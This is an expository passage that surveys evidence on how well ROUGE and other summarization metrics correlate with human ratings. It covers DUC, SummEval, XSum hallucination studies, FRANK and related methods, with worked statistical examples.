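Graham's study has some direct evidence on F1. It covers 192 versions of ROUGE, which come from eight ways of counting matches, the choice of recall, precision or F1, and three yes-or-no settings. One of these is whether to reduce words to their stems, so that "kill" and "killed" match. Another is whether to leave out common words, and the third is whether to use the mean or the median of a system's scores. The correlations with the combined human assessment ranged from 0.293 to 0.786. These are the figures for the customary trio with the mean score and the words left as they were:

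| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

F1 did better than recall in every row, so switching from recall to F1 was an improvement on these data. Precision did better still. Graham argues that earlier tests had favored recall because coverage is itself a kind of recall. The recall and F1 columns can differ because DUC 2004 limited summaries by bytes, so their word counts could vary somewhat. Lengths varied far more on CNN/DailyMail, where the systems that Sun and colleagues compared differed in length by a factor of two.

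The best ROUGE version was ROUGE-2 precision with stemming and without common words, at 0.786. BLEU, the usual measure in machine translation, did slightly better, at 0.797. BLEU is based on n-gram precision, with a penalty for texts that are too short.

Graham tested these differences for significance with Williams' test, which compares two metrics' correlations with the same human scores and takes into account how strongly the metrics correlate with each other. BLEU's lead of 0.067 over one version of ROUGE-3 was significant, but its lead of 0.141 over one version of ROUGE-L was not, because BLEU correlated less strongly with that version of ROUGE-L. BLEU's small lead over the best version of ROUGE was not significant. Of the versions in the table, ROUGE-1 F1 and ROUGE-L F1 were each significantly beaten by at least one other metric, but ROUGE-2 F1 was not.

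Williams' test can miss real differences between metrics. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* tried it on a case with a known answer, using later ratings of CNN/DailyMail summaries. The paper compared ROUGE-1 with a deliberately damaged version that used only a random part of each candidate's words, and the test almost never detected that the full version was better. So when Williams' test finds no difference between BLEU and ROUGE, that is weak evidence that they are equally good. False positives are also a risk, because 193 metrics make 18,528 pairs to compare and some differences will look significant by chance. The best version in one year's data may not be the best in another's.

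Still, the choice of ROUGE version can change a published ranking. Graham rescored 12 systems from a 2014 comparison that had used the median recall of ROUGE-2. With the best version, the fourth-place system moved to first and the second-place system fell to seventh. The top three systems had originally been within 0.03 points of each other.

### Good summaries and close scores

DUC's systems were weak by later standards, and a metric that works on weak summaries may not distinguish good ones from better ones. *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (Peyrard, 2019) examined this problem with data from the 2008 and 2009 contests, by then called the Text Analysis Conference (TAC). The best systems of those years had since become baselines, so no human ratings existed for summaries as good as those of newer systems. Peyrard therefore compared metrics with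 each other. If two metrics rank the same good summaries differently, at least one must disagree with human judgment.

To get good summaries, Peyrard used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines sentences from the articles and keeps the combinations with the highest scores. It ran once for each of five metrics, including ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and produced about 1,760 different summaries per topic. Peyrard then selected those that beat LexRank, an older extractive method, on at least one metric, which left about 102 per topic. Kendall's tau between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was −0.19 on the selected summaries, compared with 0.53 on the summaries that people had rated at TAC. Changing a good summary to raise one of these scores would therefore lower the other slightly more often than not.

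Part of this comes from how Peyrard selected the summaries. A summary with a poor ROUGE-2 score could enter the top group only by scoring well on another metric, which alone lowers the correlations. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, found that the problem isn't limited to good summaries. They sorted Peyrard's summaries by their average score over all the metrics and divided the range into equal thirds. Tau between the recall versions of ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L averaged 0.69 over the full range, but 0.29 in the bottom third, 0.32 in the middle and 0.49 at the top. These averages include only statistically significant values, which probably makes them too high, but they don't suggest that agreement is worst among good summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, too, these two metrics agreed best in the top third.

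Bhandari and colleagues conclude that metrics agree more when summaries vary widely in quality and less when they are all similar, whether good or bad. This seems right. Peyrard's top group covered a narrower range than the full set, so lower agreement was to be expected. However, Peyrard notes that the group's range was about as wide as that of the human-rated summaries, where agreement was high. The way the group was selected may explain the rest of the drop.

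The spread in quality among systems also affects how well ROUGE correlates with human judgments. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* compared ROUGE-1 with human coverage scores for 25 systems on CNN/DailyMail. Tau was 0.73 over all pairs of systems, but 0.0 for pairs whose ROUGE-1 scores were within half a point of each other. The second figure is a rough estimate because there were few such pairs. Half a point was also the average improvement over earlier systems that recent papers had reported on the dataset.

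## SummEval: expert ratings of neural summarization systems

Researchers had tested ROUGE mainly on DUC and TAC summaries, but by 2019 they were using it to compare neural systems trained on CNN/DailyMail. Fabbri and colleagues therefore collected human ratings for these newer systems. Their dataset, SummEval, became a common test for other metrics, including LLM judges (large language models prompted to rate summaries).

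### The systems and the judges

Fabbri and colleagues randomly chose 100 articles from the CNN/DailyMail test set and obtained summaries from the developers of systems published between 2017 and 2019. Five crowd workers and three experts rated each summary from 16 neural systems, three extractive and 13 abstractive. The paper also gives expert ratings for Lead-3, which would explain why *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) counts 1,700 summaries from 17 systems.

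The judges saw the article, its reference summary and five machine summaries in random order, and rated every summary from 1 to 5 on fluency, coherence, faithfulness and informativeness. They marked down fluency for sentence fragments and wrong capitalization, and informativeness for repetition and minor details. The informativeness rating was therefore stricter than coverage at DUC, which did not penalize extra material.

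All three experts had written about summarization, two in conference papers and one in a senior thesis. The crowd workers, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97% or more. They earned an average of $12 an hour. Fabbri and colleagues doubted the quality of the crowd ratings and used only the experts' ratings to test the metrics.

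### The correlations

For this test, Fabbri and colleagues scored each summary against 11 references: the original and ten from an earlier project. Other researchers later resampled these references to see how much the choice of reference matters. The table shows the system-level Kendall's tau between the scores and the expert ratings. CHRF counts shared sequences of characters instead of words, and the last row uses the length of the summary as its score.

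| Metric | Coherence | Faithfulness | Fluency | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| CHRF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Length | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Seventeen systems form 136 pairs. A tau of 0.41 means that ROUGE-1 put 96 of them in the same order as the experts' informativeness ratings and 40 in the opposite order. For ROUGE-L and coherence, the split was 73 to 63, barely better than chance. With so few systems, tau has to reach about 0.37 to differ significantly from zero at the 95% level, and none of the four ROUGE-L values is that high.

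ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 correlated better with faithfulness and fluency than with informativeness, although word overlap is supposed to measure informativeness. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the faithfulness result may come from how much the systems copied from the article. Twelve of the 17 systems also had average faithfulness ratings between 4.82 and 4.99, so much of that ranking depends on differences of a few hundredths of a point.

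Three systems account for a large part of ROUGE's success with informativeness. T5, BART and Pegasus are large models that their developers first trained on huge amounts of general text and then on summaries. They had the highest ROUGE scores and also the highest informativeness ratings. The paper prints both ROUGE scores and expert ratings for 15 systems, counting Lead-3 and one version of Pegasus. Over these 15, the tau between ROUGE-1 and informativeness is 0.39. Without the three pretrained models, it falls to 0.12. For ROUGE-L and coherence, the same step takes tau from 0.05 to −0.36, so among the other 12 systems a higher ROUGE-L usually went with a less coherent summary. (The printed ROUGE scores appear to use the usual single reference, so these values differ slightly from those in the table.)

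### Bottom-Up and Lead-3

One of those 12 systems is Bottom-Up, an abstractive system from 2018. It first selects the parts of the article worth copying, and then a pointer-generator writes the summary and can copy only from those parts. Bottom-Up has higher ROUGE scores than Lead-3, but the experts rated Lead-3 higher on every quality. They also rated the reference summaries.

| | Bottom-Up | Lead-3 | Reference |
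|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.412 | 0.399 | – |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.187 | 0.175 | – |
| ROUGE-L | 0.382 | 0.361 | – |
| Average length in words | 57 | 87 | – |
| Coherence | 2.73 | 4.16 | 3.26 |
| Faithfulness | 4.25 | 4.98 | 4.47 |
| Fluency | 4.42 | 4.94 | 4.79 |
| Informativeness | 3.38 | 4.14 | 3.77 |

Another evaluation produced the same ROUGE ranking. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) scored both systems on the CNN/DailyMail test set, and Bottom-Up again scored higher on ROUGE-1, 0.415 to 0.402.

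Length explains part of the reversal. With a typical reference of 55 words, the formula F1 = 2m/(r + c) gives m = 0.412 × (55 + 57)/2, or about 23 matching words, for Bottom-Up and 0.399 × (55 + 87)/2, or about 28, for Lead-3. These figures are rough because the published score is an average over many articles, but they suggest that Lead-3 covered more of the reference and scored lower because its 30 extra words brought only five extra matches. The experts still found Lead-3 more informative, even though they were told to penalize excess information. News articles put the main points first, which helps Lead-3. When Kryściński and colleagues had people mark the most important sentences in 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, nearly 60% of the important information was in the first third.

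The largest of the four gaps is in coherence, and length doesn't explain it. Lead-3 returns three consecutive sentences as the journalist wrote them, so they follow on from each other. Bottom-Up joins copied phrases into new sentences, and ROUGE doesn't measure whether one sentence leads to the next.

Another part of the explanation is that the experts rated the references themselves below Lead-3 on all four qualities. A system that reproduced every reference word for word would get a perfect ROUGE score, but by these ratings its summaries would be worse than the article's first three sentences. Many references are incoherent because they are bullet points joined end to end, and some contain material unrelated to the article. One ends with an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news. Kryściński and colleagues found links, leftover web code and similar noise in about 4% of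 the test set.

The mismatch between ROUGE-L and coherence for Lead-3 holds against nearly every system, not just in one pair out of 136. Lead-3 has a lower ROUGE-L than 13 of the 14 other systems with printed figures, but a higher coherence rating than 13 of the 14. Only BART, at 4.18, is rated higher for coherence.

### Why matching word pairs is not a test of grammar

Some researchers treat each version of ROUGE as a measure of a different quality. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who present an extractive system in *Text Summarization via Global Structure Awareness*, write that ROUGE-2 counts shared bigrams "to reflect local fluency". The idea has some appeal because adjacent words in a well-written reference probably make good English together, so a candidate with many of the same pairs contains many short stretches of good English.

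But a sentence can contain all the reference's bigrams and still be ungrammatical. Suppose the reference is "the incident was caught on camera", which has five bigrams. The candidate "the incident was caught on camera camera camera" has seven, and five of them match, so its ROUGE-2 is 2 × 5/(5 + 7) = 0.83. The candidate "a tourist filmed the incident" is grammatical, but only one of its four bigrams, "the incident", matches, so its ROUGE-2 is 2 × 1/(5 + 4) = 0.22. ROUGE-2 does not penalize a grammatical error more than a harmless rewording.

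The problem is even clearer with extractive systems. The system of Zhang and colleagues deletes sentences from a document until the rest is short enough. TextRank, one of the older methods they compare it with, also selects whole sentences, so both return sentences that a journalist wrote. Their ROUGE-2 scores on CNN/DailyMail are 21.2 and 12.2 respectively, on the 100-point scale. Two selections of newspaper sentences are unlikely to differ that much in fluency, so the gap must come mostly from which sentences each method kept.

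In SummEval, ROUGE-2 predicted fluency ratings no better than ROUGE-1, which ignores word order. Its tau was 0.48, compared with 0.52 for ROUGE-1. The difference amounts to three pairs of systems, so it doesn't show that ROUGE-1 is better. But if shared word pairs measured fluency, as the "local fluency" description implies, ROUGE-2 should have had the higher tau.

Both values are still well above zero, so ROUGE does correlate with fluency. Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2023) argue in *Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria* that some correlations of this kind are spurious. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* describes their test, in which they deliberately damaged summaries. For example, they ruined the grammar by putting every verb into its dictionary form ("the guard slip and lose his footing"), or made the summary false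 by replacing people's names with other names from the article. Reference-based metrics that correlated well with fluency and faithfulness on SummEval failed to detect the damage. With ROUGE, stemming would hide many of the verb errors.

The likely reason, as the DUC data suggested, is that systems with better content also tend to write better. To separate the two qualities, Ernst and colleagues propose sorting the summaries into groups with nearly the same rating on one quality, calculating the metric's correlation with another quality inside each group, and averaging the results, with more weight for larger groups. If ROUGE correlates with fluency only because both rise with informativeness, the correlation should largely disappear among equally informative summaries.

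Three annotators with graduate-level training in language processing rated Zhang and colleagues' summaries for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They did not rate fluency, the one quality that ROUGE-2 was supposed to cover, so the study has no human evidence on it.

### How reliable the raters were

All of this takes the experts' ratings as the standard, but the experts did not agree very well at first. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 after their first round, lower than the 0.49 for the crowd workers. Fabbri and colleagues considered both values too low and held a second round for the experts. If one expert's rating was more than two points away from another's, and the other two experts were within a point of each other, the outlying expert had to recheck the rating. If a gap of that size had no clear outlier, all three rechecked theirs. The experts could see each other's scores during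 this round, and alpha rose to 0.71.

A few changed ratings can raise alpha a lot, because the version for numerical scales squares the differences between raters. If three experts give a summary 5, 5 and 2, the squared differences are 0, 9 and 9, a total of 18. If the third expert changes the 2 to a 4, the total drops to 2.

Some of the changes must have corrected real mistakes, such as a false statement that one expert had missed. But an expert who sees that two colleagues gave a five has a reason to move toward five regardless of the summary's quality. Fabbri and colleagues recognized this risk and encouraged the experts to stay critical. Even so, the agreement of 0.71 was measured after the three experts had seen each other's answers, so it does not estimate how well three new experts would agree if they worked alone. The first-round figure of 0.41 is probably closer to that.

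The experts still disagreed most about coherence and informativeness. Their disagreement would lower any metric's correlation with those ratings, so it may explain some of ROUGE's weak results, but not all of them, because CHRF reached correlations of 0.40 for coherence and 0.59 for informativeness on the same ratings.

The crowd ratings are a bigger problem. Fabbri and colleagues averaged the experts' ratings and the crowd workers' ratings of each summary separately and found a Pearson correlation close to 0 between the two averages. A metric that matched one group's ratings perfectly would therefore be almost useless for predicting the other group's ratings of single summaries.

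There are good reasons to trust the experts more than the crowd workers. The spread of the crowd workers' ratings looked much the same for all four qualities, as if they had rated their overall impression instead of judging each quality separately. They also missed obvious faults. They gave an average of 4.4 for informativeness to the reference that ends by advertising Manchester United news, while the experts gave it 2.3.

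A similar thing happened in Gao and Wan's study of dialogue summaries, which *A Critical Look* cites. Five crowd workers rated 14 systems, and the average faithfulness ratings ranged only from 3.21 for the worst system to 3.40 for the best. Gao and Wan did not believe that the systems were so alike, so they had three students rate summaries instead. The crowd workers had produced 7,000 annotations in a day, while the students needed about ten days for 4,200.

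*A Critical Look* also questions the use of researchers as experts. Most studies of news summaries count people with experience in summarization or language processing as experts, and their guidelines cover the kinds of error that interest developers. People who write or read summaries for a purpose may care about other things. For example, CNN/DailyMail references get low coherence ratings, but a list of loosely connected points may be all a news website needs.

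Showing judges a reference can also influence their ratings. *A Critical Look* reports one study in which annotators rated a summary lower when it appeared next to a reference, even a false one. In another, metrics like ROUGE generally agreed better with ratings from judges who had used a reference, and sometimes correlated negatively with ratings from judges who had not. SummEval's judges always had the reference in view, so ROUGE's correlations in the table may be somewhat higher than they would have been without it.

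### An earlier test with crowd workers only

Kryściński and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SummEval, had already tested ROUGE on 13 neural systems. They used 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, five crowd workers per article and the same four qualities. With one reference, the Pearson correlations between ROUGE and the ratings ranged from 0.03 to 0.08. Kendall's tau was higher, from 0.27 to 0.31 for all systems and from 0.42 to 0.49 for the three extractive systems alone. Three systems form only three pairs, so a single ranking without ties can give a tau of only 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1. The published values therefore appear to be averages over articles, which would make them summary-level correlations that shouldn't be compared directly with SummEval's.

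The low Pearson correlations are weak evidence against ROUGE. SummEval's crowd workers used the same scales, and their ratings had almost no relation to the experts'. If the ratings from 2019 were equally noisy, no metric could have correlated strongly with them. Kryściński and colleagues were surprised that the correlations became slightly weaker when they used ten references instead of one, but the same doubt applies to that result.

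Two other experiments in the paper don't depend on quality ratings and are more informative. In the first, five people summarized each article and highlighted the sentences they had drawn on. The articles averaged about 17 sentences, and at least three of the five people agreed on only 0.6 of a sentence per article. When the writers had three questions to answer in the summary, the figure rose to 1.4. A single writer's reference therefore reflects choices that most other writers would not have made, and ROUGE lowers a candidate's score for making different ones.

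For the second experiment, the researchers themselves checked 200 summaries by abstractive systems and found factual errors in 60. One article was about Brady Olson, a teacher who tackled a student who had opened fire at a school. According to the summary, Olson "opened fire on Monday morning". Nearly every word of that summary also belongs in a correct one, so word overlap does little to reveal the error.

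### How large a difference has to be

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* also used SummEval to test differences of up to half a point, the typical published gain. It compared metric scores with the experts' informativeness ratings for 16 systems. The tau for ROUGE-1 was 0.45 over all 120 pairs of systems, but 0.08 for the closest fifth, which were less than half a point apart. ROUGE-1 therefore ranked about 13 of these 24 pairs in the same order as the experts and 11 in the opposite order. For BERTScore, tau fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 for its own closest fifth.

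The gap between Bottom-Up and Lead-3 was 1.30 points, larger than any gain in the 23 papers that *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations* surveyed (0.12 to 1.28 points). ROUGE-1 still ranked that pair wrongly on all four qualities, so even a lead of that size doesn't guarantee that a system is better.

ROUGE was more reliable when the score differences were larger. T5, BART and Pegasus each scored at least 2.7 points higher than the 12 other systems with printed scores, and the experts rated each of the three as more informative than any of the 12. ROUGE therefore ranked all 36 pairs correctly, but the pairs all depend on the same three models, so they are weaker evidence than 36 separate tests. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations* likewise found that ROUGE ranked pairs correctly when they were 5 to 10 points apart. These data don't give an exact threshold, but a one-point lead is weak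 evidence of a better system and a five-point lead is strong evidence.

The experts' ratings may be too imprecise to rank systems of similar quality. If two systems are equally good, chance decides which gets the higher average rating, and no metric can predict it. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations* tested the ratings' precision by repeatedly drawing random samples of the rated articles and ranking the systems by their human ratings. Even with samples of 100 articles, the tau between two such rankings was only about 0.8 to 0.85. ROUGE's correlation with the ratings is even less certain. When the researchers calculated ROUGE-2 only on the 100 rated articles, the 95% confidence interval for its tau ran from −0.09 to 0.84. Scoring the systems on all 11,490 test articles made the metrics' intervals about half as wide on average, but it could not make the human ratings more precise.

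The other dataset in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations*, where the tau over all pairs was 0.73, took its ratings from *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020). In that paper, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues studied 11 extractive and 14 abstractive systems on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. They split each reference into about ten or eleven short facts, and four crowd workers marked which ones a candidate contained. One reference about a football match had 13 facts, such as "Bayern Munich won 6 - 1", and BART's summary contained seven of them. For each article, the researchers discarded the worker who disagreed most often with the majority. The alpha among the remaining workers was 0.66, close to what SummEval's experts reached only after seeing each other's scores, so crowd workers can evidently be reliable when the question is simple enough.

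The difference between 0.73 and 0.45 probably has more to do with what the raters were asked to do than with the systems. Bhandari and colleagues' crowd workers checked candidate summaries against the reference, as the DUC assessors had done, while SummEval's experts judged them against the article. ROUGE is a fairly good substitute for human judgments made against the reference, but a poorer one for those made against the article.

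Bhandari and colleagues also tested the metrics on only the best systems. They used the recall versions, so their results don't carry over directly to F1. ROUGE-2 still correlated highly with the human scores when the top systems were all extractive or all abstractive, but the correlations of all the metrics fell when the two kinds were mixed. Comparing an extractive system with an abstractive one, as with Lead-3 and Bottom-Up, therefore seems especially risky.

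Differences of less than half a point still appear in new papers. On CNN/DailyMail, the system of Zhang and colleagues has a ROUGE-1 of 44.05, below BART (44.16), Pegasus (44.17) and the extractive system MatchSum (44.41). Their three annotators rated it highest of the four, with an average of 4.30, and MatchSum lowest, with 3.63. The ROUGE-1 and annotator rankings match on only one of the six pairs of systems, with Pegasus ahead of BART. This comparison is imprecise, because the annotators read 50 documents from each of several datasets and the paper doesn't report ratings for the news articles separately.

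## Hallucinated content in one-sentence news summaries

In the SummEval data, from CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 agreed fairly well with the experts' faithfulness ratings. Agreement was much weaker in similar tests on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence references. Annotators found unsupported content in about three quarters of the machine summaries, and the ROUGE scores of these summaries differed little from those of the faithful ones.

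### References that go beyond the article

*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, for systems that write their own sentences. Each article opens with a sentence that summarizes the story, usually written by the article's author. The researchers removed this sentence and used it as the reference, so a system has to produce it from the remaining text. The references average 23 words and the articles 431.

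Copying sentences from the article scores badly on XSum. The first sentence left after the reference summary is removed has an average ROUGE-1 of 0.163, compared with 0.407 for the opening sentences of Daily Mail articles. Even picking the article sentence that best matches the reference would reach only 0.298. These scores are low because 36% of the words and 83% of the word pairs in XSum references don't occur in the article, compared with about 17% and 54% for CNN/DailyMail.

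Some of the new words are paraphrases, but others state facts that the rest of the article never mentions. For example, if a journalist gives a footballer's full name in the opening sentence and only the surname afterwards, cutting the opening sentence also removes the first name. King, Shen and colleagues (2022) checked 20 references from each dataset by hand in *Don't Say What You Don't Know*. The articles did not directly support 17.8% of the words in the XSum references, compared with 1.6% for CNN/DailyMail.

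One of their examples is about the football club Cheltenham Town, who according to the reference "have signed Hibernian striker Brian Graham on a free transfer". The rest of the article doesn't mention the player's first name, his position or the lack of a fee. BART, the pretrained model that did well in SummEval, began its summary almost the same way but got all three details wrong, writing that the club had signed "midfielder Scott Graham on loan until the end of the season". The reference has 15 words, BART's summary has 19, and they share nine, so ROUGE-1 is 2 × 9/(15 + 19) = 0.53.

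King and colleagues trace such errors to the way models learn. In a sample of 43 summaries of player signings, all gave the player's full name and 88% gave the position. A model that learns to imitate these summaries will assign a probability of only about 12% to leaving the position out. If it assigns 30% to "midfielder", it will favor "midfielder" over leaving the position out, even though "midfielder" will be wrong 70% of the time. This account is simplified, but it fits the finding that BART's summaries named the most common positions even more often than the references did.

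ROUGE rewards the same guesses. The article supports "striker" no better than "midfielder", but "striker" would have matched the reference and raised BART's ROUGE-1 to 2 × 10/34 = 0.59. By the rule for added words, inserting a guess raises the expected F1 when its chance of matching the reference is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.53, a 27% chance is enough.

A system can therefore become more faithful while its ROUGE score falls. King and colleagues built a method that stops BART from writing words that seem to lack support in the article, and that sometimes produces no summary. Expert annotators found its XSum summaries more faithful than BART's in 24% of cases and less faithful in 13%. On the 8,345 test articles for which it produced a summary, its ROUGE-1 was 0.431, compared with 0.442 for BART, so anyone relying on ROUGE alone would have rejected the method.

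### What annotators found

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) conducted the main study of invented content in XSum summaries, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. For each of 500 test articles, they collected the reference summary and one summary from each of four neural systems. Three annotators, fluent in English and trained in two pilot rounds, read each summary next to the article and marked the words that the article did not support. They labeled each marked passage as intrinsic (misstating something in the article) or extrinsic (adding something new).

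The systems were the pointer-generator, which can copy words from the article; TConvS2S, which Narayan and colleagues introduced with XSum; TransS2S, which was trained only on XSum; and BertS2S, which has the same design but starts from a language model pretrained on general text. The table shows the share of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word in common, so the percentages are conservative.

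| Summaries | ROUGE-1 | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 0.300 | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S | 0.309 | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TransS2S | 0.323 | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S | 0.384 | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Reference | – | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The references contain unsupported content about as often as the machine summaries, but the journalists presumably knew their additions were true. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* points out that checking a summary only against its source counts such background facts as hallucination. Maynez and colleagues therefore had annotators also check the hallucinated machine summaries against Wikipedia and Google, and few turned out to be true. For BertS2S, 26.9% of summaries were faithful to the source, and including those that were unfaithful but true raised the share to 34.7%. For the other three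 systems, the share rose by 2.6 to 5.4 percentage points.

ROUGE-1 correctly ranks BertS2S first but ranks the other three systems in reverse order of faithfulness. It therefore orders three of the six pairs correctly, which gives a system-level tau of 0. This is weak evidence, because the ROUGE differences among the three weaker systems were not statistically significant.

The results for single summaries rest on more data. Maynez and colleagues used Spearman's coefficient, which, like Kendall's tau, depends only on the order of the items. The correlation with faithfulness was 0.20 for ROUGE-1, 0.16 for ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and 0.19 for BERTScore. An entailment classifier, which estimates whether the article implies the summary, reached 0.43. The correlations with whether the summary was true were all lower, at 0.13 for ROUGE-1 and 0.26 for entailment. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination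 Detection Benchmarks* (2026) cites this study and two later ones to support its claim that ROUGE-L and BERTScore have limited validity for faithfulness.

One article in the study reports that Zac Goldsmith won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The pointer-generator summarized it as "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". The party, the first name and the event are wrong, but this summary has a ROUGE-1 of 0.457, above the system's average of 0.300.

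### What one wrong word does to the score

A single wrong word can make a summary false, but it is only one word in ROUGE's count. The reference in the next table is a sentence from an example in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021): "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2019". The first three candidates repeat it with one change, and the last is a true paraphrase.

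| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "malaria" instead of "Ebola" | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| "2014" instead of "2019" | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| "was not approved" instead of "was approved" | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| US regulators cleared the initial Ebola shot in 2019 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.38 |

The negated sentence has the highest ROUGE-1 even though it means the opposite of the reference. It contains all 12 words of the reference and adds only one, so its score is 2 × 12/(12 + 13) = 0.96.

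Replacing one matching word with a wrong one lowers ROUGE-1 F1 by 2/(r + c), where r and c are the numbers of words in the reference and the summary. When both have 23 words, the typical length on XSum, the drop is 4.3 points. If a system makes one such mistake in every tenth summary, its average falls by only 0.4 points, which is less than the typical published gain of half a point. If the correct word was not in the reference, the mistake doesn't change the score. *GO FIGURE* (2020) proposes testing for this weakness by checking whether a metric's scores follow the level of factual inconsistency in the summaries.

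Pagnoni and colleagues studied which errors the metrics detect in real summaries. Their benchmark, FRANK, contains 2,250 summaries, generated by five systems for 250 CNN/DailyMail articles and by four systems for 250 XSum articles. For each sentence, three crowd workers who had passed a qualification test judged whether it was factually correct and, if not, chose the type of error from a list. On a sample of 20 summaries, their majority verdict agreed closely with an expert's (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86).

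The workers found at least one error in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries. The XSum summaries came from the same four systems that Maynez and colleagues had studied. The higher figure is probably due to the looser rule, under which two of the three workers were enough to establish an error. On CNN/DailyMail, the most common errors were naming the wrong person or thing and using pronouns that referred to the wrong person or to nobody. On XSum, they were adding information from outside the article and naming the wrong person or thing.

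Pagnoni and colleagues tested which errors a metric detects by leaving out one group of errors at a time and recalculating the metric's correlation with human judgments. If the correlation drops, the metric had been detecting that group. ROUGE-L did best with unverifiable content, which consists of information from outside the article and sentences too garbled to understand. It did poorly on faulty links between sentences, and its correlation was negative for errors about who did what, when or where. One would expect this from counting words, because invented information often brings in words that the reference doesn't contain, while a summary that mixes up two people from the article may use the same words as the reference.

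### Copying raises both scores on CNN/DailyMail

Much of the apparent conflict between the XSum and SummEval results comes from copying, as Fabbri and colleagues suspected. A summary made of sentences copied from the article is nearly always faithful, and on CNN/DailyMail it also gets a good ROUGE score because most of the words in the references come from the article.

The CNN/DailyMail systems of that period copied heavily from the articles. Kryściński and colleagues scored ten abstractive systems against the first three sentences of each article instead of the reference summary. Their ROUGE-1 scores rose from 0.40–0.42 to 0.52–0.70, so these summaries were much closer to the opening of the article than to the reference.

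FRANK found errors in 26% of the pointer-generator's summaries on CNN/DailyMail, where the system often copies whole sentences. On XSum, where the same kind of system can no longer rely on copying, more than 96% of summaries had errors. *FEQA* (2020) likewise found more factual errors in sentences that overlapped less with the article.

On XSum, copying still makes a summary faithful but no longer gives it a good ROUGE score. A baseline that returns the first remaining sentence of the article would be faithful almost by definition, yet its ROUGE-1 is 0.163, less than half that of BertS2S. Maynez and colleagues did not include such a baseline, but adding it to their four systems would create four more wrongly ordered pairs and lower the system-level tau from 0 to −0.40.

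Among the ten abstractive systems on CNN/DailyMail, Bottom-Up had the highest ROUGE-1 despite having the least overlap with the opening sentences, so copying doesn't fully explain the scores. FRANK's crowd workers found errors in 62% of Bottom-Up's summaries.

Another part of the conflict disappears when single summaries are compared. SummEval correlates the averages of whole systems, while FRANK uses partial correlations, which remove the differences between systems and between datasets. These partial correlations show whether a system's higher-scoring summaries are also its more accurate ones. For ROUGE-1, the partial correlation is 0.12 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.15 on XSum, so ROUGE is about equally poor on both datasets at identifying a given system's more accurate summaries.

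*BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) is designed to increase copying from the article and needs no training. A language model writes a summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after scoring every possible next token. *BLooP* adds a fixed bonus to a token's score if that token directly follows the previous one somewhere in the article. For example, if the article contains "good example" and the model has just written "good", then "example" gets the bonus.

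With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, BLooP raised ROUGE-2 on CNN/DailyMail from 0.170 to 0.181, while ROUGE-1 hardly changed (0.402 to 0.404). ROUGE-2 also rose by two to three points for two other models. For example, the reference summary of an article about the football club Sheffield Wednesday mentions that its chief executive joined in January 2011 and had worked at three other clubs. Llama's ordinary summary left this out, but its summary with BLooP included it in nearly the same words as the article.

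Annotators from an Indian crowdsourcing company compared Llama's summaries of 50 articles with and without BLooP. They judged the BLooP summary more faithful in nine cases and less faithful in four, with 37 ties. BLooP won 24 comparisons of informativeness and lost 26, and every comparison of readability was a tie. Iyer and Caragea call the gain in faithfulness significant, but if BLooP made no difference, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur about 27% of the time. An improvement is plausible because copied phrases are less likely to be invented, but 13 decided cases are too few to confirm it.

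The copying also reduced how many of the reference words missing from the article appeared in Llama's summaries, from 4.0% without BLooP to 2.0% with it. This matters little on CNN/DailyMail. On XSum, which the study did not include, the same bonus would probably make summaries more faithful but lower their ROUGE scores.

### Automatic faithfulness checkers

Dedicated checkers compare the summary with the article and don't need a reference. An entailment checker uses a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the probability that the article implies the summary. The classifier that Maynez and colleagues used was trained only on pairs of single sentences, but its score still correlated with faithfulness more than twice as strongly as ROUGE-1 did.

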